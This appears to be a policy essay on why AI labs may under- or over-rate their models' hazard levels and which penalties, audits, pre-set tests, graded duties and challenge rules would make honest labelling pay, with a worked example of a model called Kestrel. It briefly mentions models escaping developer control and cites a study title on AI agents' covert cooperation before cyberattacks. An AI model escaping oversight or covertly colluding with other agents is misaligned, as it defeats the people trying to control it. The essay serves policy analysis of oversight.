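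Surprise inspections would partly work for AI too. Gujarat's regular audits were scheduled in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An AI evaluator could test a released model's safeguards through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the lab which requests were tests. For unreleased models, evaluators need the lab's cooperation, and labs can be inconsistent about giving it. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

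Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders still cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. That makes it hard to say how often labs' labels are wrong, let alone how much a given kind of check would improve them.

### How large must the penalty be?

An outside check can deter a false label only if being caught is costly enough. A company that thinks purely in money will label honestly if

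chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false label

Suppose a lab gains $50 million by rating a model too low, perhaps because it can launch a few weeks earlier. If the lab has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to outweigh the gain on average, since 20 percent of $250 million is $50 million. Better detection lowers that threshold, to $100 million if the chance of being caught is 50 percent.

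California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. With a 20 percent chance of detection, that fine deters a lab only if the false label is worth less than $200,000. Even if the state caught every false label, the fine would equal only 2 percent of a $50 million gain. Deterring a lab from a gain that large, at a 20 percent chance of detection, would take a penalty of more than $250 million, so the state would have to prove more than 250 separate violations.

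Investigators must be able to prove a violation as well as detect it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab caught with a wrong label can often say that it sincerely read an unclear result the other way. If investigators detect 20 percent of false labels but can prove only half of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 10 percent, and the penalty needed to deter mislabeling doubles to $500 million.

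Other losses could be far larger than the fine. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at its November share offering at $1.3 trillion, so a fall of 0.02 percent would erase about $260 million. But nobody knows whether investors would lower the valuation. Some might treat a hidden capability as good news about the company's technology, and concern for their reputations did little to keep rating agencies honest about complex securities before 2008.

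Taking a model off the market is a more dependable deterrent, because the lab loses sales whatever investors think. The government's action in June kept Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days. If a model earned slightly more than $13 million a day in profit, a 19-day suspension would cost its owner $250 million.

Delay deters false labels when it is a punishment for them, but it encourages them when every model with a high rating has to wait for approval. An honest lab then loses sales during the wait, which a lab can avoid by rating its model too low. In the example, a three-week review that costs $40 million would raise the gain from $50 million to $90 million, and the penalty needed to deter a false label from $250 million to $450 million.

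Very large penalties can also lead labs to overstate hazards. If a regulator fines a lab $250 million whenever a low label proves wrong but ignores mistaken high labels, the lab will assign high labels too often, just as officials who are blamed only for leaks classify too much. A penalty for concealing evidence avoids much of this problem, because a lab that discloses its results and explains its judgement has less to fear from an honest mistake.

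### What can the current checkers do?

| Arrangement | Who defines the levels | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker sees | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The state sets numerical limits | Researchers choose at random and pay from a central fund | The plant's air and water | Penalties up to closure |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The law requires no outside audit; state officials receive reports | Published documents, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
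| White House accord | Each company | The company hires its auditor | Not made public | Nothing the law requires |
| EU AI Office | Mostly each developer | The Office does its own checks or appoints experts | Documents and the model itself | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines |

Under SB 53, developers must explain how they manage risk, and the state checks whether the explanations are true. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that a government that sets detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones. The added disclosure is supposed to provide the evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

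This is a reasonable start, but so far the law requires much more disclosure than checking. Developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state is also still deciding how detailed developers' frameworks must be. If a framework is vague, officials will struggle to show that a developer broke it. Hashim and colleagues report that in November California proposed independent monitors for the labs and emergency shutdown powers, which would provide some of the missing checks.

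The White House accord brings in outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force gave developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026). Companies will therefore choose their auditors before the auditors have a common standard to apply.

Hiring one's own auditor is also the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where auditors at least had numerical limits to work with and could lose their certification. The accord is voluntary, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) notes that it relies largely on the companies policing themselves. It may still help, because labs want to know about honest mistakes, such as the setting that left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for eleven months,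 and a hired auditor can catch them. But an auditor who depends on the lab for next year's contract is less likely to press the lab over a borderline rating that would delay a launch.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures from developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, fines for these developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum exceeds €250 million for any company with annual revenue above about €8.3 billion, so it is the only fine here on the scale required in the deterrence example. Its deterrent effect depends on how often the Office finds false labels and imposes fines near the maximum.

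The Office's main weakness is that it often has to judge a lab by definitions the lab wrote. Most enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice, and developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. According to Martino Lena, the code specifies the stages at which developers must make disclosures but lets them decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough.

One of her examples is OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes in capability tests, which favours false alarms over misses. OpenAI used it again for Astra and disclosed it, but its safety report presents it like any other technical detail. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, and that each developer record what it chose at each point and why.

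The list would make a capability judgement somewhat easier to repeat. If a lab records that it counted refusals as successes, another team can count them as failures and see whether the model's level changes. If it does, the label depended on that choice, and the Office can ask the lab to defend it. The list would help less with a lab that records its choices accurately but always makes the convenient one, since Martino Lena does not want the Office to set the standard itself. But the Office could compare labs and notice which one is always the outlier.

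### Who should write the scale?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper that names no author, argues that nothing else works without common standards, because examiners can't enforce requirements that don't exist. It proposes that the US government write a single hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each one, test the scale against real incidents, and publish it within six months.

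Federal examiners would then work inside the leading labs, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether each model's safeguards match its level. Companies could face civil liability if they knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs in AI used for high-risk military and intelligence work.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, sets a single threshold instead of a graded scale, according to TechSpot. The government could block a model capable of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

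Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess labs and their models. The lab could pay them, as long as this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a risk of that size would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend a model.

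| | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Several levels, each with required safeguards | One line for blocking a model |
| Who writes it | Federal agencies | Congress, from Anthropic's draft |
| Who checks | Federal examiners inside the lab | Registered evaluators, whom the lab may pay |
| Who can stop a release | Not specified | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

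The draft's evaluators are its weakest part. Registration and a promise of independence resemble the safeguards Gujarat had when auditors were falsifying 29 percent of readings. The single threshold adds to the temptation to misclassify, because so much depends on which side of it a model falls. It is also less precise than it looks, because whether a model "could" cause $1 billion in damage depends on how unlikely a chain of events the evaluator is willing to consider.

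The draft would also suit Anthropic, because requiring a judge's approval would make another sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5 much harder. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been advocating these ideas since June. The requirement may still be a good idea, since a court would force officials to show their evidence, which they did not do in June. But a hearing could take too long if a dangerous model were already in use.

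Embedded examiners would see far more than an evaluator who visits periodically, and the lab wouldn't pay them, but they might still come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The results from Gujarat are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, whereas an examiner would be in the lab every day.

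The strongest objection to a government scale is that public bodies, including the defence and intelligence agencies that would help write it, tend to over-classify. An agency that feared blame for an AI disaster could set its thresholds so low that ordinary models would need heavy safeguards.

A published hazard scale should still work better than secrecy labels, because anyone can criticise it and a lab will complain if it thinks its model is rated too high. The paper does not say who would hear a lab's appeal. That is a serious omission, because the appeals panel for secret documents has often overruled agencies.

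The paper promises a public scale, but publication isn't guaranteed either. The White House has already withheld its framework for evaluating leading models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) discuss in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. If the agencies also kept their thresholds secret, the comparison with document secrecy would be much closer.

The paper's two models for the scale assign levels differently. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes biosafety levels that describe the precautions for each level, but a laboratory's own institution usually assesses the risk and decides which level an experiment needs. AI has no comparable quantity to measure, so a government scale might be closer to the biosafety levels,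 with officials writing the definitions and AI labs applying them. In that case, examiners would have to check a lab's choice of level as well as its safeguards.

Congress now has stronger options than Anthropic's draft. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A lab's own rating would then have less influence over whether it could release a model, but the regulator would have the same reasons to be too cautious as a drug agency.

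## Which labelling rules leave least to gain from a wrong level?

Regulators who fear blame tend to set hazard levels too high, and labs in a hurry to launch tend to set them too low, so moving the decision from one to the other may just replace one error with the other. Some rules reduce the incentive to mislabel no matter who decides, by increasing the penalty for choosing the wrong level, reducing the benefit, or making the error easier for someone else to find.

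| Rule | What changes for the designator | Error it mainly reduces | How to game it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix definitions and tests before results are known | Changing the standard afterwards becomes visible | Under-designation by labs | Write a vague plan, or run the tests privately first | Before-and-after and with-and-without comparisons, mixed results |
| Require proof that a level has not been reached | A low label takes work to justify | Misses | Accept weak evidence as proof, or define the level narrowly | Case histories |
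| Replace one large jump in duties with several small ones | Staying under any one line saves less | Under-designation | Stop just below each line | Reasoning |
| Let a level rise freely but fall only after review | Lowering a label takes time and evidence | Premature downgrades | Avoid the high label in the first place | Case history |
| Make labels expire unless renewed | Keeping a label takes work | Outdated high labels | Renew everything by routine | Case history |
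| Charge for each high label | Every high label has a price | Over-designation | Give hazards a low label, or keep them off paper | Reasoning |
| Reward successful challenges | Someone else gains by exposing an error | Whichever error challengers can see | Withhold the evidence a challenger needs | Natural experiment, without cash rewards |
| Publish error counts in both directions | Both kinds of mistake hurt the designator's reputation | Both | Count only the easy cases | Reasoning |

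Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules on AI hazard labels, and none of the evidence from other fields comes from a randomised experiment. The closest is a natural experiment on challenges in professional tennis. The evidence for pre-set tests comes from comparing research done with and without them. The evidence for requiring proof, one-way levels and expiry dates comes from case histories. The case for graded duties, charges for high labels and published error counts rests on reasoning alone, though there is good evidence of how firms respond to a single large jump in duties.

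### Fixing the test in advance

Researchers running large US heart-disease trials could once measure several outcomes and decide afterwards which one to feature. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 30 trials published before 2000 with 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. The share reporting a significant benefit fell from 57 percent to 8 percent. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure did improve significantly, so almost half could have reported a success under the old practice. Other things changed around 2000, including the supply of effective new drugs, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

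Registering a study in advance does little by itself to reduce bias in the reported results. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined 15,992 test statistics from experiments in leading economics journals. Registered and unregistered studies showed about the same signs of researchers varying their analyses to get significant results. Only studies that had also registered a complete analysis plan showed fewer. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies reported positive results as often as similar studies that were not preregistered.

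A lab that promises to "test for dangerous cyber capability" has promised very little unless it also specifies the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the pass mark and what happens if the model passes. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI was the only company in July 2025 whose framework named its benchmarks, and it had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

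The plan also has to state what the lab will compare a new model with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that most frameworks compare it with existing AI, so the accepted level of danger can rise with each release. Many frameworks also don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) criticised an early Anthropic threshold for a similar gap, because a company could pick whichever estimate of existing risk suited it. They preferred an absolute limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, ideally written by a government or industry body. An absolute limit removes that choice, but nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so the lab would have to choose assumptions to estimate them.

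Fixed tests can also miss new dangers, which is why Anthropic stopped relying on them in 2024. One compromise would let a lab add tests later, but only to raise the level of the model it is assessing. Any change that lowers the level would have to wait for the next model.

### Smaller steps

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. From June 2016, Chile applied such thresholds to packaged food with added sugar or fat, requiring a warning if it contained more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that many breakfast cereal makers changed their recipes to fall just below the limits.

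When cereal makers changed their recipes to get under the label's sugar threshold, the average sugar content of cereal fell by 11.5 percent, and the new recipes made the benefit to consumers an estimated 70 percent larger than labels alone would have. Bunching below a threshold can therefore reflect a real improvement rather than gaming. A lab that keeps a model under a biology threshold by leaving dangerous data out of its training has reduced the hazard, but half-hearted testing would lower only the model's score. A sharp threshold still has a drawback, since a cereal maker that has reached 22.4 grams gains nothing from the label by cutting sugar further.

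Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain mathematically why a gentler response to a score can make the score more accurate. In their model, the score a decision-maker sees is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score without any gaming, γ is the person's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the person's treatment depends on it. Halving β halves the gaming. If everyone gamed equally, the decision-maker could simply subtract the same amount from every score. The trouble is that γ varies, so a good score may mean a good candidate or a skilled gamer.

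Suppose the decision-maker keeps adjusting β to fit the latest data until it settles at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik show that a somewhat lower value, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate decisions. A small cut from 0.7 does almost no harm to decisions based on the existing data, but it improves the data by reducing gaming. But the decision-maker has to stick to the lower value, because once the data improve, it will be tempting to rely on them more.

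Their model uses a smooth response, so it supports small steps only by analogy. Some safeguards also can't be divided into steps. A lab can monitor 20 or 60 percent of an AI model's use, but it can't partly halt training, and a thief who gets through a half-finished security system gets all the weights.

### What challenges do to the first decision

Professional tennis introduced video review of line calls in 2006. Players could challenge an official's call, and the whole stadium then saw on video where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 698 matches with and without review. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls the same distance inside, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1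 points.

Reversing an "in" call usually settles who won the point, but reversing an "out" call is more awkward because the official has wrongly stopped play and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. With review, officials seem to have shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which were less embarrassing to have reversed, even though players got a larger share of those mistakes corrected. Overall accuracy near the line did not get worse. The matches with and without review mostly came from different tournaments, and in the few tournaments with both, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and not statistically clear.

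Challenges would probably also influence how a lab labels information. If losing a challenge to a high label means relaxing a filter, but losing one to a low label means withdrawing a model, the lab has a reason to label high. If outsiders can see only the refusals, their challenges will push the lab to refuse less. A fair process has to accept challenges to both high and low labels and give challengers the evidence for both.

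Challengers could pay a deposit that is refunded if they are right about the label. This could discourage frivolous challenges without punishing good ones, as tennis does by giving players two or three challenges per set and taking one away only when they are wrong. Challengers also need someone independent to appeal to. The Federation of American Scientists reported that members of Congress could challenge secrecy labels at the Defense and State Departments, but could not take a refusal to the interagency appeals panel.

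Published error counts would help show whether challenges were pushing labels in one direction. They have to include both labels set too high and labels set too low. They work better for refusals than for ratings of whole models, because a lab rates too few models a year for a bias to show.

### Lin's price on secrecy

Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, starts from the observation that a secrecy label costs the official who applies it nothing. Economists expect people to overuse anything free, so Lin would charge for each classified word:

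cost of a document = Σ (price per word at each level × number of words at that level)

Unclassified words are free. Lin estimated a rough price for classified words by dividing the $11.6 billion the government spent on classification in 2013 by about 80 million decisions, which gives $145 per decision. At 40 words per decision, a Secret word costs about $3.60. Lin assumed a Top Secret word is worth ten times as much, or $36. A report with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would cost $8,820.

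Each office would get a budget for classified writing. It could spend any leftover money on other work, but would have to cover any excess from its other funds. Alternatively, an office could earn the right to create new secrets by releasing old ones, perhaps ten old words for each new one. Documents close to their release date would count for less, so that offices couldn't earn credit too easily.

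Lin expects and wants officials to game the charge by writing fewer classified words and separating them from harmless ones. A reviewer of an early draft worried that analysts would leave out useful detail. Lin replied that short memos are easier to read and that unclassified information is easier to share. A more serious weakness is that the charge is the same for a necessary secret and a pointless one. Lin accepts that software can't tell them apart and wants audits to continue alongside the charge.

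When the idea was first reported, Schwellenbach asked in *Could Secrecy Caps Reduce Over-Classification?* (2013) how anyone would set the budget or the price, and expected intelligence officials to object that security has no price. Lin suggested a small pilot, but there seems to be no record of one. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023) came closest to adopting the idea. It would have made each part of an agency pay into a declassification fund in proportion to the classified records it created, which Senator Warner's office called effectively a "tax". But the bill fixed only each office's share of the total, so if every office halved its output, nobody's share would fall. Congress instead passed a companion bill, according to *Cornyn, Warner Bill to Reform Security Classification System Signed Into Law* (2023), from Senator Cornyn's office. The sponsors' summary of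 that bill lists training, better technology and a review of security clearances, but no charge.

### Where the rules conflict

**Requiring strong evidence of safety for a low label puts the high label on more safe items.** If a lab may use the low label only when the chance of a hazard is below 1 percent, the cost model (with d = 2 and one item in ten hazardous) predicts that only 1.4 percent of hazardous items will get the low label, but 58 percent of safe items will get the high one. That standard makes sense only if labelling a hazardous item low does at least 99 times as much harm as labelling a safe item high. Under the US secrecy rule, officials in doubt should choose the lower level, which has the opposite effect.

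Better tests ease this conflict. If d rises to 3, the same 1 percent standard puts the high label on only 24 percent of safe items. A lab that must prove its model safe therefore gains from testing well, whereas it would gain from testing badly if the high label applied only after danger was proven. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the lab where a miss would be very harmful. A doubtful model could get a provisional high label with lighter duties, as Astra did in August 2026, to limit the false alarms. The provisional label needs a deadline, after which the full duties apply unless the lab has ruled out the high level. Otherwise the lab could leave the question open indefinitely.

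**Outdated labels accumulate under one-way rules.** If a safe model has a 16 percent chance of a false alarm on each test, and its level can rise but never fall, it has a 50 percent chance of a high label after four independent tests and an 82 percent chance after ten. Real tests share many errors, so high labels would accumulate more slowly. Anthropic's rule against lowering a jailbreak's calculated severity is a milder one-way rule.

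US air-pollution law shows why a regulator might still want such a rule. A factory counts as a "major source" if it could emit 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant or 25 tons of several, and it must then use the strictest controls. Those controls often bring emissions below the limit. From 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required the factory to keep them anyway, under a policy known as "once in, always in". The agency withdrew the policy in 2018. It estimated that the 2020 rule replacing the policy would add 919 to 1,258 tons of emissions a year, according to *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a history by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). After a partial reversal, Congress and the EPA fully restored the 2020 rule in 2025 and 2026.

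The EPA (2019) argued that a permanent label discourages factories from cutting pollution, because they get no relief if they do. The objection is fair, but low emissions from a factory under strict controls don't show that it would stay clean without them. Likewise, a lab can't justify a lower level by pointing out that nobody misused a model while its safeguards were working. It should have to show that the model is less dangerous than people thought, or that attackers can now get the same help elsewhere.

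An expiry date forces someone to look at old labels, but it can also remove a label that is still needed. The 2023 Senate bill would have ended most secrecy labels after 25 years, though the president could have postponed a release for up to ten years at a time. Earlier deadlines for US secrets led to a large backlog of reviews. For minor AI hazards, such as a category of refused questions, the label could lapse if nobody renews it on time. For a model that might help build a weapon, a missed deadline should trigger an outside review, and the label should stay in force until the review ends.

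**Charging for high labels is dangerous where a miss could be catastrophic.** If an official privately loses 9 units from a miss and 0.1 from a false alarm, the ratio is 90. A charge of 0.81 per high label raises the loss from a false alarm to 0.91 and lowers the loss from a miss to 8.19, which restores the socially correct ratio of 9. But for a lab that already loses too much from high labels, the same charge would raise the share of hazards missed from 56 percent in the earlier example to 63 percent.

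Lin's charge suits secrecy offices but is wrong for labs rating their own models. A lab would ignore a small charge if it bore the full cost of a catastrophe, but it can't lose more than it owns, however many people are harmed. Labs need a reward instead, such as the free computing that some biosecurity experts propose for developers who manage access properly. Even for secrecy, charging offices for keeping a label would be safer than charging them for applying it. Lin's proposal already does this partly, since a document that an office declassifies within weeks or months need not count towards the charge.

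### A model just below the line

Suppose a lab gives a hypothetical model, Kestrel, 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 48. The lab set its threshold for a High rating at 50. Staff believe Kestrel would solve about 55 with more attempts and better tools.

A High label would cost the lab $40 million in delays and safeguards. If someone later proves that the label was too low, the lab must pay for the missing safeguards and loses another $30 million in fines and sales, for a total of $70 million. The chance of that is only 5 percent, because the lab designed the test and nobody can show that 48 was the wrong result. A low label therefore costs $3.5 million on average, compared with $40 million for an honest one. The lab's best choice is to stop testing, which it can do without lying because Kestrel did solve 48 tasks.

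Now suppose the rules fix the tasks, tools and number of attempts before the lab finishes training. Duties cost $8 million for a model that solves 30 tasks and rise by $8 million for every ten more, up to the same $40 million at 70. Outsiders can rerun the test and receive part of the fine if they prove the reported score too low, which raises the chance of exposure to 30 percent. Reporting Kestrel's true score of 55 now costs the lab $24 million. Reporting 48 costs $16 million plus a 30 percent chance of losing another $38 million, for an average of $27.4 million, so the honest report is cheaper on average.

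| Rules | Cost of an honest label | Average cost of a low label | Lab's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff, lab's own test | $40 million | $3.5 million | Low label |
| Single cutoff, pre-set test and challenges | $40 million | $21 million | Low label |
| Graded duties, lab's own test | $24 million | $17.9 million | Low label |
| Graded duties, pre-set test and challenges | $24 million | $27.4 million | Honest label |

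In this example, the rules work only in combination. With a single cutoff, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 57 percent for an honest label to be more profitable than a false one, but with graded duties 21 percent is enough. If the extra loss were $10 million instead of $30 million, the lab would go back to the low label even under the full set of rules.

A lab could still save money by slightly understating a score. If Kestrel solved exactly 50 tasks and the lab reported 49, a challenger would struggle to prove the report false, because scores vary from run to run. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the low label costs an average of $19.8 million, compared with $24 million for the honest one. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) finds a similar incentive in a simulation of companies that describe how they will use an AI system in order to get it certified. Without a penalty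 for false descriptions, companies told the truth in only 2.4 percent of 500 simulated cases. A strong penalty cut the rate of unsupported approvals from 46 percent to 0.2 percent, about the same as if every company had been truthful. In some cases, a tiny distortion was enough to get certified, and only an enormous penalty would have deterred it. The paper argues that a regulator can tolerate such distortions if they hide little danger. Graded duties help keep that danger small, because Kestrel's lab would avoid $8 million of safeguards instead of $40 million.

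Graded duties also make it cheaper to exaggerate a model's hazard level. Moving Kestrel up one level would cost the lab $8 million, which would be worthwhile if the publicity brought in $10 million. Under the single cutoff, a lab with a harmless model would have had to spend $40 million to call it dangerous. Challengers should therefore also be able to contest a score that is too high.

The 30 percent chance of exposure is the assumption most likely to fail. Kestrel's public version would refuse many of the hacking tasks, so a challenger who used it would get a misleadingly low score. Challengers would need the version the lab tested, which lacks the usual refusals, and the lab has good reason not to share it. A randomly assigned auditor working on the lab's premises could run the test instead.
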